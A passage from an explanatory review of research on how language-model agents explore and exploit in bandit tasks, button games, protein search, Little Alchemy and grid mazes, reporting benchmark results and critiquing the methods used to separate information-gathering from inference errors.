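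Summarizing the history requires deciding which past results are similar enough to combine, and that can be harder than the agent's own choice. A linear regression can do this, but it assumes that rewards follow a linear pattern. Nie and colleagues built their film task to fit that assumption, but outside an experiment nobody knows in advance whether it holds.

Harris and Slivkins tried summaries that make weaker assumptions. They either showed the model only the past contexts most similar to the current one, grouped similar contexts and averaged each arm's rewards within a group, or combined the two methods. The model then had to name the best arm for a new context, without needing to explore.

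With two arms, contexts of two numbers and 4,000 past rounds, GPT-4 was right about 80 to 90 percent of the time when it answered immediately. With five arms and contexts of five numbers, GPT-4o reached only about 60 percent with the best method, and grouping alone was barely better than guessing. Linear regression did clearly better on this larger task. It also beat every version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on a task with text contexts and nonlinear rewards.

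Letting a model write and run code is another way to avoid a fixed summary. The code does the arithmetic, but the model still has to choose a suitable calculation. On a small numerical task, a Python interpreter improved both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4 overtook GPT-5.2. The experiment with GPT-4 took more than six hours and cost about $70, compared with less than five minutes and a few dollars without code. On the task with written contexts, GPT-4o did worse with code than with any other method.

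Krishnamurthy and colleagues also describe a simpler method by Monea and colleagues, which shows the model a random part of the raw history each time. It needs no averages, so it also works with contexts. The changing selection probably makes the model's choices vary, which would be random exploration from outside the model. The method improved performance but still did worse than standard algorithms.

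### Notes in place of the full record

In longer tasks, the record may not fit into a model's prompt, so developers replace it with running notes. In their three search tasks, JafariRaviz and colleagues replaced the record of earlier queries with a short hand-off note at regular intervals. They tested Qwen2.5-7B with 48 queries per run. The scores are shares of the best possible result.

| Task | Full record | Best version with notes | Simple search program |
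|---|---|---|---|
| Find the highest point of a hidden curve | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Find the best branch of a tree | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Find true/false settings that meet hidden conditions | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

Each task needed its own kind of note. For the curve, the note sorted the points tried so far and marked the gaps between them. For the settings, it counted how often the model had tried each value. The notes also included a question about whether the model had explored every part of the search space. They added no new results, but they showed where the model had the least information, and identifying those areas is a large part of directed exploration. The gains therefore don't show that a shorter record is enough by itself.

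A model can also write the notes itself, so people don't have to design them for each task. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 in five tasks, including Wordle and Twenty Questions. At each step, the model updated its notes with the latest result and then chose an action from the notes alone. Success fell by up to 17 percent for Gemini, 58 percent for R1 and 50 percent for V3, compared with when the models saw the full history.

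The models left out facts, drew wrong conclusions from new results and sometimes recorded events that had not happened. These mistakes persist because the model can no longer check the original record. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a summary can't contain more information about the task than the history it came from, and that later choices can't draw on whatever the summary omits.

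Training can reduce the performance lost by summarizing history. Lidayan and colleagues rewarded a model for writing notes from which past information could be reconstructed, which cut its gap to the full-history version from 21 to 8 percent on a programming task. *MaxIM* (2026) trains a separate model to write the notes and leaves the agent that reads them unchanged.

For exploration, notes also need to record how sure the agent is. The note "red gives a reward about half the time" can be equally true after two presses and after two hundred, but red is worth testing again only in the first case. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains one model to keep notes and another to act on them. According to *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), each of these notes is a claim about the environment with a word for how certain the claim is. That word could serve the same purpose as the counts in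 a bandit summary. Researchers could test this by having a model keep such notes in the five-button game and comparing its suffix failures with those it has when a program writes the summary.

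## Separating the gathering of information from its use

In the five-button game, GPT-4's score couldn't show whether a summary helped the model interpret its results or choose better presses. An agent can do badly on a bandit because it collected the wrong evidence or because it misread good evidence. In an ordinary bandit, an agent that misreads its results will probably also test the wrong arm next.

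### A game with two stages

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated the two skills by putting them in different stages of a game. The game has four buttons, A to D, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90 percent of the time, and the other three show red 50 percent of the time. The player knows these rates but not which button is biased.

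The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without earning anything, then names the biased button. It wins 100 points for a correct answer and loses 100 for a wrong one. A program hides up to three buttons in each round, so the player can't always press its favourite. This helps distinguish a player who follows the evidence from one who repeats a press out of habit.

Forty-six people played 100 games each. Twenty-eight language models also played, eight of them at both low and high reasoning effort, with at least 1,400 games per setting. The paper calls the high setting extended reasoning. In this game, "sampling" means pressing buttons to gather evidence and is unrelated to sampling temperature.

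### Working out which button is biased

A red result is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from any other. A green result is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. A player can therefore give every button a weight of 1, multiply a button's weight by 1.8 for each red and by 0.2 for each green, and divide by the total of all four weights to get its probability of being the biased one. Here are three presses of button A:

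| Results so far | A's weight | Probability of A | Probability of each other button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Red | 1.8 | 37.5% | 20.8% |
| Red, red | 3.24 | 51.9% | 16.0% |
| Red, red, green | 0.65 | 17.8% | 27.4% |

One green outweighs two reds, because the biased button rarely shows green.

Guiomar and colleagues print a full game in which C showed red five times in seven tries, A did so three times in four, and B and D each did so once in two. The weights are 1.17 for A, 0.76 for C and 0.36 each for B and D, so A is the best answer, at 44 percent. At low effort, the open model gpt-oss-20b mentioned only C's first two reds and answered C. At high effort, it listed all 15 results and answered A.

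Even for the correct answer, the model used a shortcut, mostly comparing the buttons' shares of red, which were 75 percent for A and 71 percent for C. A model using this shortcut would choose a button with one red out of one over a button with nine reds out of ten, although the first has a weight of 1.8 and the second a weight of about 40.

### Sampling loss and inference loss

To divide up a player's errors, Guiomar and colleagues imagined an ideal judge who sees only the evidence that the player collected and names the button with the highest probability:

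sampling loss = ideal player's success rate − ideal judge's success rate with this player's evidence

inference loss = ideal judge's success rate with this player's evidence − this player's own success rate

The ideal player both presses and answers as well as possible. It succeeds in 41.7 percent of games with two rounds and 83.4 percent with fifteen, and averages 67.8 percent across all lengths. With the evidence that people collected, the judge would have been right in about 66.5 percent of games, while people themselves were right in about 61 percent. People lost 1.5 percentage points through the evidence they collected (sampling loss) and 5.8 through how they used it (inference loss).

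The table gives the losses for people and for some of the models that played at both effort levels. The success rates follow from the losses.

| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
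| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 | 61% |
| Grok 3 mini, low effort | 6.2 | 1.7 | 60% |
| Grok 3 mini, high effort | 4.5 | 2.0 | 61% |

At high effort, the models did about as well as people overall. They collected worse evidence than people did but judged it well, whereas people sometimes misjudged the good evidence they had collected.

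Across the eight models, extended reasoning reduced inference loss by an average of 10.9 points and sampling loss by only 3.0. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people at every setting, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort. Its sampling loss was 2.8 points, and the comparison is consistent with both no gap and a gap of 3.5 points.

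The contrast between 10.9 and 3.0 somewhat exaggerates how much more reasoning helped inference than sampling, because bad sampling loses fewer points than bad inference in this game. At low effort, GPT-5 almost entirely ignored the evidence when choosing which buttons to press, yet its sampling loss was only 7.3 points. A player who ignores the evidence in the final answer can lose several times as much. Extended reasoning removed nearly 80 percent of the low-effort inference loss and a little under 40 percent of the low-effort sampling loss.

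Other explanations for the gap look weaker. Models sometimes chose a hidden button or gave an unreadable answer, which people's screens didn't allow, but the contrast remained when the researchers left out games with invalid presses. Too little reasoning before each press is also unlikely to be the cause, because at high effort gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before a press and only 2,000 to 5,000 before a final answer.

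Centaur, the model trained on human choices, did no better than comparable Llama models and scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its training evidently did not teach it to play this game as people do.

### Why the best press is the likeliest button

The best rule for gathering evidence in this game is to press whichever available button is currently most likely to be the biased one. That may seem odd, since the player already knows most about that button. Suppose A has shown red once, the other buttons are untried and one press remains:

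| Last press | After red | After green | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A again | Name A | Name another button | 44.2% |
| Untried button B | A and B are equally likely | Name A | 37.5% |

Without a last press, the player would name A and be right 37.5 percent of the time. Pressing B adds nothing, because neither result gives a better answer than A. Pressing A helps, because a green would make the player switch answers. A player who always chose the least-known button would waste the press.

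The rule can also favour untried buttons. If A had shown green first, its probability would have fallen to 6 percent and the three untried buttons would have been the likeliest, so the player should then have tried one of them.

Guiomar and colleagues proved that the rule is optimal for every game length they used, by working backwards from the last round through all 490,314 possible combinations of results. They also found that it fell short of the best strategy by up to 0.23 percentage points in versions of the game with a weaker bias or fewer hidden buttons.

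Sampling loss therefore measures something different from the information bonus in the horizon task. In the horizon task, a machine's average could be almost anything, and each play narrows the range, so a player with several choices left has a reason to try the less-known machine. In the button game, the player already knows the possible rates and only has to find out which button has the higher one. An agent that always chose the least-tried option would look like a strong directed explorer in the horizon task but would sample badly in the button game.

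A high sampling loss is therefore not evidence that a model lacks directed exploration. At low effort, GPT-5 hardly favoured the most likely button even late in the game, which is almost the reverse of premature exploitation. The small effect of reasoning on sampling also does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that thinking increased directed exploration in a two-armed bandit.

People may have achieved their low sampling loss without considering what they would learn. If a player treats red as a reward, greedy choice comes close to the best rule, so people could have sampled well just by pressing the button that had shown red most reliably. Presses also carried no penalty, so the game, unlike a bandit task, doesn't test whether a player will give up reward for information.

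### What changes when a model reasons

Guiomar and colleagues fitted a choice model to describe how players differed. It had separate terms for memory, for how closely presses and final answers followed the evidence, and for habits such as favouring one letter or repeating the last press. The memory term could weight all results equally or give more weight to early or recent ones.

With extended reasoning, the models' memory moved closer to equal weighting, their final answers followed the evidence much more closely, and they usually repeated themselves less. Their button presses improved less, and still followed the evidence less closely than the ideal player's. The researchers found the same pattern with a direct measure, the probability of the button pressed divided by that of the most likely available button, on which a perfect player scores 1. The models' average rose from 0.67 at low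 effort to 0.75 at high effort. People scored higher, especially when their favourite button was hidden.

The researchers then looked at the activations of gpt-oss-20b, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. A linear formula could predict the model's choice from these activations at both effort levels. In one example game, the evidence switched from favoring C to favoring A at about round 11. At high effort, the activations moved from a pattern typical of choosing C to one typical of choosing A by round 14, but at low effort they stayed near the pattern for C.

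This fits the choice model's account of a low-effort player who holds on to early evidence, but it's a correlation from one game. The activations also came from the last five tokens of the reasoning, when the language model had probably settled on its answer, so they may show what it had decided but not how it weighed the evidence.

### Testing each skill alone

Harris and Slivkins separated gathering information from using it by giving a language model one part of the task and a program the other. The first version of their study (January 2025) covered models before GPT-5, and the 2026 version added GPT-5 models.

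#### Using evidence that a program supplies

In the exploitation tests, the model read a record of past results and chose the best option for the next round only. In the button version, the record listed the reward of every button in every round, so a wrong answer could not come from a failure to explore. GPT-5-mini's perfect score on that version, and the failures of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, therefore reflect how well each model interpreted the record.

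Simple statistics still did better on harder versions of the task. In one, the model used a record of 200 past rounds to recommend one of 20 films to a new user. Harris and Slivkins tested the full record and three shorter versions of it. The scores are average ratings over 500 users, on a scale of 0 to 5.

| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| Results from the 10 most similar users | 3.83 | 3.86 |
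| Averages for 10 groups of users | 2.45 | 2.59 |
| Averages for the 5 most similar of 40 groups | 3.57 | 3.65 |

Linear regression scored 4.06. GPT-5-nano did far worse than GPT-5.2 with the full record but matched it when a program picked out the ten most relevant users, so its main difficulty seems to have been finding the useful part of the record. Both models did worse when given averages over ten broad groups, probably because each group mixed users with different tastes. Regression was also far cheaper and ran in milliseconds to seconds, while Harris and Slivkins estimate that a model call with a long record took one to four minutes.

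#### Proposing options to try

In the exploration tests, a model proposed a short list of options from a very large set. UCB then played 1,000 rounds of a bandit with only those options. The table shows the average reward per round, where 1 is the maximum.

| Task | List from a language model | Other lists |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 10 of 1,682 films for a user with unknown tastes | 0.74 (Mistral-7B), 0.67 (Qwen-2.5) | 0.57 (random films) |
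| Choose 19 films | 0.68 (both models) | 0.62 (one random film per genre), 0.60 (random films) |
| Write 5 titles for a research paper from its abstract | 0.75 (GPT-4o) | 0.44 (similar existing titles), 0.29 (GPT-4o told only the field) |
| Answer an open question in a few words | 0.5 to 0.6 (four models) | below 0.1 (random points) |

The film rewards came from users' ratings, and a statistical method filled in missing ones. The title rewards measured how close a proposed title was in meaning to the real one, and are averaged here over 41 research fields. For the open questions, the target was a deliberately contrarian answer written by another language model.

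All the models beat the alternatives, but some alternatives were weak. A random point in the space of meanings isn't a sensible answer to any question. The film test did not compare the models with a list of the films with the highest average ratings, which requires no language model and might have done well. When Harris and Slivkins filled in the missing ratings by another method, Mistral-7B's lead over ten random films shrank from 0.16 to 0.09.

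The title test also shows how much of the success came from knowledge rather than exploration. When GPT-4o wrote only one title, UCB had nothing to choose between, yet the average reward was already 0.71. Four more titles raised the average by only 0.04.

Proposing options is a useful skill, because a standard bandit algorithm can't try every possible title. But the models wrote their lists before seeing any reward, and UCB then decided which options needed more testing. The results therefore don't show directed exploration in the sense of responding to uncertainty about past outcomes. A model may also propose worse options once it has a record to build on. In the laboratory tests by Akke and colleagues, models stayed close to experiments already in the prompt.

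### Diagnosing an agent

Two agents can get similar scores even when they gather information very differently. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models 60 noisy measurements, in 15 rounds of four, to find the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants. On a computer-generated set of variants, DeepSeek V3.1 used 91 percent of its measurements to re-test variants, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14 percent. Their final picks were worth 7.76 and 7.69, respectively, on a scale where the best variant was worth 8.76.

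Karim and Keon divided the shortfall into two parts. Exploration loss is the gap between the best variant overall and the best one the agent measured, and selection loss is the gap between the best one measured and the agent's final pick. Almost all of DeepSeek's shortfall was exploration loss. Gemini explored about as well as a simple scripted strategy but had a larger selection loss, because it often picked a variant that had one lucky reading.

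Selection loss differs from inference loss because it compares the pick with the variants' true values, which even an ideal judge wouldn't know. When Karim and Keon applied a better statistical rule to Gemini's existing readings, the picks hardly improved, so Gemini had made no large error in interpreting them. It had too few readings of its leading variants, a shortage that Guiomar and colleagues' method would count mainly as sampling loss.

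The remedies differed too. Giving DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Opus 4.7 a summary of past readings changed their re-testing rates by at most five percentage points, but giving them a list of ten untried variants cut those rates sharply. On data from a real protein, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried an average of only 2.4 and 3.9 different variants per game without the list, and adding it greatly improved their final picks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a replay that used the last round to re-test its leading variants recovered only about a quarter of its selection loss, so the model probably needed to re-test throughout the game.

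A developer can find the source of an agent's errors by giving the agent's evidence to a good statistical method and, separately, giving the agent evidence that a good algorithm collected.

| Method with the agent's evidence | Agent with good evidence | Likely error | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does well | Does badly | Misreading evidence | More reasoning, a summary, or a program that does the statistics |
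| Does badly | Does well | Gathering the wrong evidence | A list of untried options, forced early trials, or an algorithm that chooses what to test |
| Does badly | Does badly | Both | Better reading first, because the agent needs it to decide what to test next |

The first swap needs no new queries if the developer has kept the agent's records. This swap isn't enough on its own, because an agent that gathers little evidence can't misinterpret much. In the button game, a player who collected no evidence would have an inference loss of zero, since even an ideal judge could only guess.

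Some tasks have no ideal judge, but a developer can still check whether the agent ever came across the right option. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) describes tests in which agents use search tools to find the item a person is referring to. Agents often chose correctly once the item had appeared in their results, but many failures happened because it never appeared, and better final reasoning would not fix those.

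An agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute for these checks because, in the tests by Akke and colleagues, the models' stated intentions to explore had little relation to their choices.

After finding a gathering error, the developer still has to work out its direction, for example whether the agent re-tests too little or too much, and that depends on the task. In Karim and Keon's computer-generated set, the scripted strategies used about 23 to 38 percent of their measurements on re-tests. On the two real proteins, where the best variants were further apart, the best strategy used at most 1 percent. An agent that used 20 percent would be re-testing too little on the computer-generated set and too much on the real proteins.

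## Tests in games, mazes and maps

A bandit offers the same arms every round, but in other tasks an action often changes what the agent can do next, as when opening a door reveals new rooms. Researchers have tested language models in games and maps of this kind and found some of the same faults as in bandits, especially a tendency to stay with whatever worked early (premature exploitation). Some reasoning models did much better, and two models from 2026 solved every map in one test. It is harder to tell why a model explores from these tests than from bandits.

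### Choosing what opens up the game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used Little Alchemy 2, a game in which the player combines two elements to make a new one. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air. Water and fire make steam, for example, and the player can then combine steam with other elements. All the starting pairs work, but only 3,452 (1.3 percent) of the 259,560 possible pairs among the game's 720 elements make anything, so a player who guesses blindly will fail more and more often.

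Pan and colleagues considered two reasons for choosing an element. The first is uncertainty, which is high for elements the player has rarely used:

uncertainty = √(log T / (t + 1))

T is the number of attempts and t is the number of times the player has used the element. After 100 attempts, an unused element scores 2.15 and one used 20 times scores 0.47. The score is nearly the same as UCB's bonus.

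The second reason is empowerment, meaning how many new combinations an element opens. The element "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to only one. For a pair of elements, the formula is:

empowerment of a pair = chance that the pair works × sum over possible results of (chance of that result × its empowerment)

Suppose a pair has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, it makes "human" 20 percent of the time and "alien" 80 percent. Its empowerment is 0.5 × (0.2 × 83 + 0.8 × 1) = 8.7. Pan and colleagues took their estimates from a neural network built for an earlier study of human players, then adjusted them as each game went on. An ordinary bandit has no equivalent of empowerment, because pressing a button never adds another button.

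Each language model made 500 attempts per game. Its prompt included the rules, its current elements and its past attempts. The human data came from 29,493 players.

| Player | Average number of elements found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, beat people, and the other three models did worse than people. The abstract names only o1 as an exception to this weaker performance. An appendix describes DeepSeek-R1 as near human level, although its average in the main results is twice the human average.

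The comparison favours the models, because 90 percent of the people stopped before 500 attempts and the average player made only about 159. In one game, DeepSeek-R1 had 48 elements at attempt 200, which is much closer to the human result. If o1 found elements at a steady rate, it would have had about 56 after 159 attempts, and it probably had more, since new elements get harder to find. It would still be ahead of people, but perhaps by much less than in the table. GPT-4o would be further behind people than in the table.

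Pan and colleagues fitted a regression to predict whether a player would choose an element, based on the element's uncertainty, its empowerment and the attempt number. People responded to both uncertainty and empowerment. Most of the language models gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1 gave it more weight than people did.

Raising the sampling temperature increased the weight on uncertainty but had no clear effect on the weight on empowerment. The models repeated fewer pairs of elements, but most of the new pairs they tried made nothing. Pan and colleagues call this uncertainty-driven exploration. It could also be random exploration, because a model that repeats itself less will more often use elements it has rarely used, even if it chooses at random.

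Prompting may have helped more than Pan and colleagues conclude. When advised to reason, check past attempts and try varied combinations, GPT-4o found 43 elements, about as many as people did. They report no significant improvement (t = −1.17, p = .30), but the negative sign suggests that they compared the prompted model with people, since the prompted model scored above GPT-4o's original average. If so, the test doesn't show whether the advice helped.

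### Do the models decide too early?

Pan and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B by training a sparse autoencoder on each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a set of features, most of which are inactive at any one time. They then looked for the feature in each layer that best matched uncertainty, empowerment or the model's choices.

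The feature that correlated most strongly with uncertainty was in layer 2 (a correlation of 0.73), and the one that correlated most strongly with empowerment was in layer 72 of 80 (0.55). The feature that best predicted choices was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues concluded that the model thinks "too fast", choosing before it has computed empowerment. The order was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, with uncertainty at layer 7, choices at layer 15 and empowerment at layer 22.

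Their follow-up experiment casts doubt on this explanation. When they switched off the empowerment feature in layer 72 of the 70B model, its choices depended even less on empowerment. This could not have happened if the model had already settled its choices in layer 1.

The early match with choices has a simpler explanation. Uncertainty depends on how often the model has used an element, which is reflected in how often the element's name appears in the prompt. An early layer could detect that repetition, and a feature that tracks it would also predict choices if the model tends to repeat or avoid familiar elements. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the 70B model's attempts invalid, so the feature seems to do more than guide exploration. Strengthening either feature did not improve play.

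The analysis also covered only models that did badly. Pan and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with GPT-4o's over the first 150 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more and kept returning to past attempts and possible pairs, while GPT-4o chose quickly. This fits the idea that longer reasoning helps, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Measuring what the agent has not found

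The number of elements found is a reasonable score in Little Alchemy because discovery is the goal. In other tasks, an agent may have to give up reward to explore, so a low score can mean that it is exploring well. In *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025) therefore judged exploration by how well a perfect player could do with what the agent had discovered.

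Their agents moved through mazes or grids of rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points. An episode ended when the agent had collected three balls or run out of steps. The layout stayed the same across episodes, and the agent kept a record of what it had seen. The prompt told it to explore and gather information about the balls.

After each episode, a program calculated the best route through the balls the agent knew about. Grams and colleagues then split the missing reward in two:

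exploration gap = best possible reward − reward of the best route the agent could know about

exploitation gap = reward of the best route the agent could know about − reward the agent collected

The paper gives a small example, in which the best possible reward is 15 points:

| Episode | Agent collected | Best known route | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
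| Second | 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 |

In the second episode, the agent earned 6 fewer points but discovered part of a better route. Its regret doubled from 6 to 12 points, and its exploration gap halved.

The split resembles the one between sampling and inference losses in the button game, but the exploitation gap is not necessarily an error, because an agent told to explore should often pass up the best route it knows.

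Grams and colleagues tested eleven models and compared them with a random walker, a program that chose every action at random. The table shows results from the grids of rooms for eight of the models. The exploration gap is a share of the maximum reward after the last episode.

| Agent | Exploration gap | Rooms explored | Points collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.06 | 88% | 11.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.07 | 79% | 13.9 |
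| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 67% | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 57% | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 58% | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 54% | 11.4 |
| Random walker | 0.32 | 69% | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 50% | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 30% | 5.2 |

Only o1-mini, Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the random walker. Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had slightly smaller gaps than the walker, but Grams and colleagues did not consider these differences reliable. GPT-4o collected more than three times as many points as the walker without discovering clearly better routes. Ranking the agents by points would also put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of o1-mini, which explored far more.

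All the models had larger exploration gaps in the mazes, where an early turn restricts what the agent can reach later. The models tended to go back to areas where they had found high rewards early, much as they settle on an early favourite in bandit tasks. Changing the instructions did not always help. Models with fewer than 9 billion parameters still had large gaps when prompted only to look for new places.

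Models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, generally explored better, but this may not hold for other tasks. In JafariRaviz and colleagues' tree search, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 0.95 out of 1 with 60 queries, while GPT-5 outside its reasoning mode scored 0.77. The simple search program scored 0.94 with only 36 queries, so extra queries didn't make up for GPT-5's weaker search.

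The exploration gap works best when a program can calculate the ideal route. Grams and colleagues tried Llama 3.3 70B in place of that program and found its estimates unreliable. The balls in their test also have fixed values, so one visit reveals everything about a ball. An agent never has to decide whether to re-test a doubtful result, which is a large part of exploring a noisy bandit.

### Finding steps that no sensible strategy would take

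The exploration gap shows what an agent missed but not which steps were mistakes. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) judged individual steps without knowing the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

Their agents walked around a grid in which they could see only their own cell and the directions open to them. Some cells contained tasks, and most tasks had prerequisites. Visiting a task showed the agent which other tasks were connected to it, but not where they were. An agent that found a task too early had to complete the prerequisites and come back. Agents won by completing a final goal task within a step limit. The tasks had random four-character names, such as D7UX.

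Park and colleagues first work out where a sensible agent could be heading. A task is "ready" if the agent has found it and completed its prerequisites.

| What the agent knows | Sensible destinations | How a mistake counts |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited cells next to visited ones | Exploration error |
| The goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Another task is ready, and no unvisited cells remain | Any ready task | Exploitation error |
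| Another task is ready, and unvisited cells remain | Either kind | Both |

A step is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any sensible destination. This test misses some errors when there are several destinations, because an agent walking back and forth between two of them is always getting closer to one. Park and colleagues therefore keep a "stale score", which resets whenever the agent enters a new cell or completes a task. The score rises when the agent closes a loop, uses the same connection between cells more than twice or visits the same cell more than twice. If there are several destinations, a step that raises the score is also an error.

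Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a three-cell corridor that it has already explored. It goes up, back to the middle, down and back to the middle again. The first three moves don't count as errors, since looking into a side branch once is reasonable. The fourth is an error because it is the agent's third visit to the middle cell, and every later move is also an error if the agent keeps pacing.

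The rule does not penalise an agent for preferring one sensible strategy over another, but it misses some wasted moves. As written, the formula never counts entering a new cell as an error, even when the goal is ready and the agent has nothing left to look for.

#### Results for models from 2025 and 2026

Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal in every game. Models with fewer exploration errors succeeded much more often. The logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 95 percent of the variation in success across models, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1 percent.

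The link with exploration is partly built into the task, because an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found. An agent that gets lost also keeps walking until it runs out of steps, so it has more chances to make exploration errors when it fails.

The perfect scores are a clear improvement on the results from older models. They also contrast with *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which reports that even frontier models did poorly in partly hidden grids and often backtracked needlessly. However, Park and colleagues set a generous limit of three steps per open cell in their maps. An agent can visit every cell in fewer than two steps per cell by walking down each path and back. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can search methodically and remember what it found, but it doesn't require the model to choose carefully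 which places are worth exploring.

The two best models also searched differently. In the second half of a game, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept stepping into new cells on its way to the goal. Claude Opus 4.6 took routes it had already used, even when a route through new cells was just as short. Neither approach is clearly better, since new cells have no value once the agent has the information it needs to finish.

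Weaker models improved when the prompt changed. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 63 percent of games with no advice, 80 percent when told to prioritise exploration and 50 percent when told to prioritise exploitation. These percentages are consistent with 54 games per prompt. With that many games, the rise from 63 to 80 percent could be due to chance (p = .09), but the difference between the two kinds of advice probably isn't.

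A running summary helped more. In it, a program listed the cells the agent had visited, the reachable cells it had not visited, and the tasks that were ready. The agent could have worked all of this out from its own history.

| Model | Success without summary | Success with summary | Exploration errors without summary | Exploration errors with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 52% | 89% | 0.17 | 0.03 |
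| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 93% | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The error figures are shares of the steps on which exploring was a sensible option. (The paper gives GPT-4.1's rate without a summary as 0.12 in the comparison of prompts, so the figures are safest to compare within one experiment.)

Much of these models' difficulty therefore seems to have been keeping track of where they had been. This agrees with the bandit results in which a summary helped GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, although here too the program does part of the models' work.

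### When knowledge stands in for exploration

In Little Alchemy, a player can get some idea of what an element can do from its name, which isn't possible with the colour of a button in a bandit. For example, a player who knows that people use tools can guess that "human" will be useful before trying it. Using such knowledge is a sensible way to explore, but it makes a high score harder to interpret.

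Players have published lists of Little Alchemy 2's combinations online, and a model that has memorized them could find many elements without exploring. It would probably also get a high empowerment weight, because it would mostly use elements that appear in many recipes. o1's result could therefore come from better planning, better recall or both.

Researchers can reduce the role of memory by removing familiar details. Park and colleagues used random task names, and Karim and Keon scrambled their real protein data so that models could not answer from memory. But the test then no longer shows how well an agent uses what it knows. Little Alchemy, for example, would be mostly guesswork with meaningless names, even for a very good explorer.

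Park and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge matters using four maps in which the tasks were steps in cooking pasta. They labelled the tasks with either random codes or meaningful names such as "Tomato Pasta". With the meaningful names, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15 to 45 percent and it made fewer exploration errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 25 percent of games with either set of labels, but it made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors with the meaningful names.

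If each figure comes from 20 games, GPT-4.1's improvement could be due to chance (p = .08). It is also unclear how the names would guide exploration, since they suggest which ingredients the agent needs but not where to find them on the map. The names may simply have made the tasks easier to remember.

A model's knowledge can help much more when it includes information about which options are good, as it did when GPT-4o proposed paper titles in Harris and Slivkins's study. Whether an agent succeeds through knowledge or exploration matters when it meets something its training didn't cover, though a developer may not care otherwise.

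### Testing directed exploration in a map

Unlike the horizon task, none of these three tests can separate directed from random exploration. In a map, the agent's earlier steps determine both what it knows and where it can go, so two agents rarely face the same choice. An agent may enter an unvisited room to find out what is inside, to get somewhere else, or because it picked a door at random.

A comparison with a random walker helps a little, because an agent that does clearly better must be doing more than moving at random. But it could be following a fixed route that ignores what it has found. The step limit in Park and colleagues' maps doesn't help, because the prompt told the agents that the limit was hidden, so they could not deliberately explore less as the end approached.

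Researchers could put a controlled choice into a map by writing the agent's history themselves, as they do with the forced choices in the horizon task. Suppose the history shows that the agent can reach only one of two rooms in each episode. One room contains a ball worth 7 points. The other room, which the agent has never entered, contains a ball equally likely to be worth any whole number of points from 1 to 10.

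With one episode left, the known room is better because it gives 7 points, while the unknown room gives an average of 5.5. With six episodes left, always choosing the known room earns 42 points. Trying the unknown room first and then choosing the better room for the other five episodes earns an average of 5.5 + 5 × 7.6 = 43.5. An agent that chooses the unknown room more often with six episodes left than with one shows directed exploration.

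To measure random exploration as well, researchers would need to vary the value of the balls between visits. The record could then show two visits to each room, and researchers could check whether the agent's choices become noisier when more episodes remain. As in a bandit task, they would also need to swap the positions of the rooms and vary the story.
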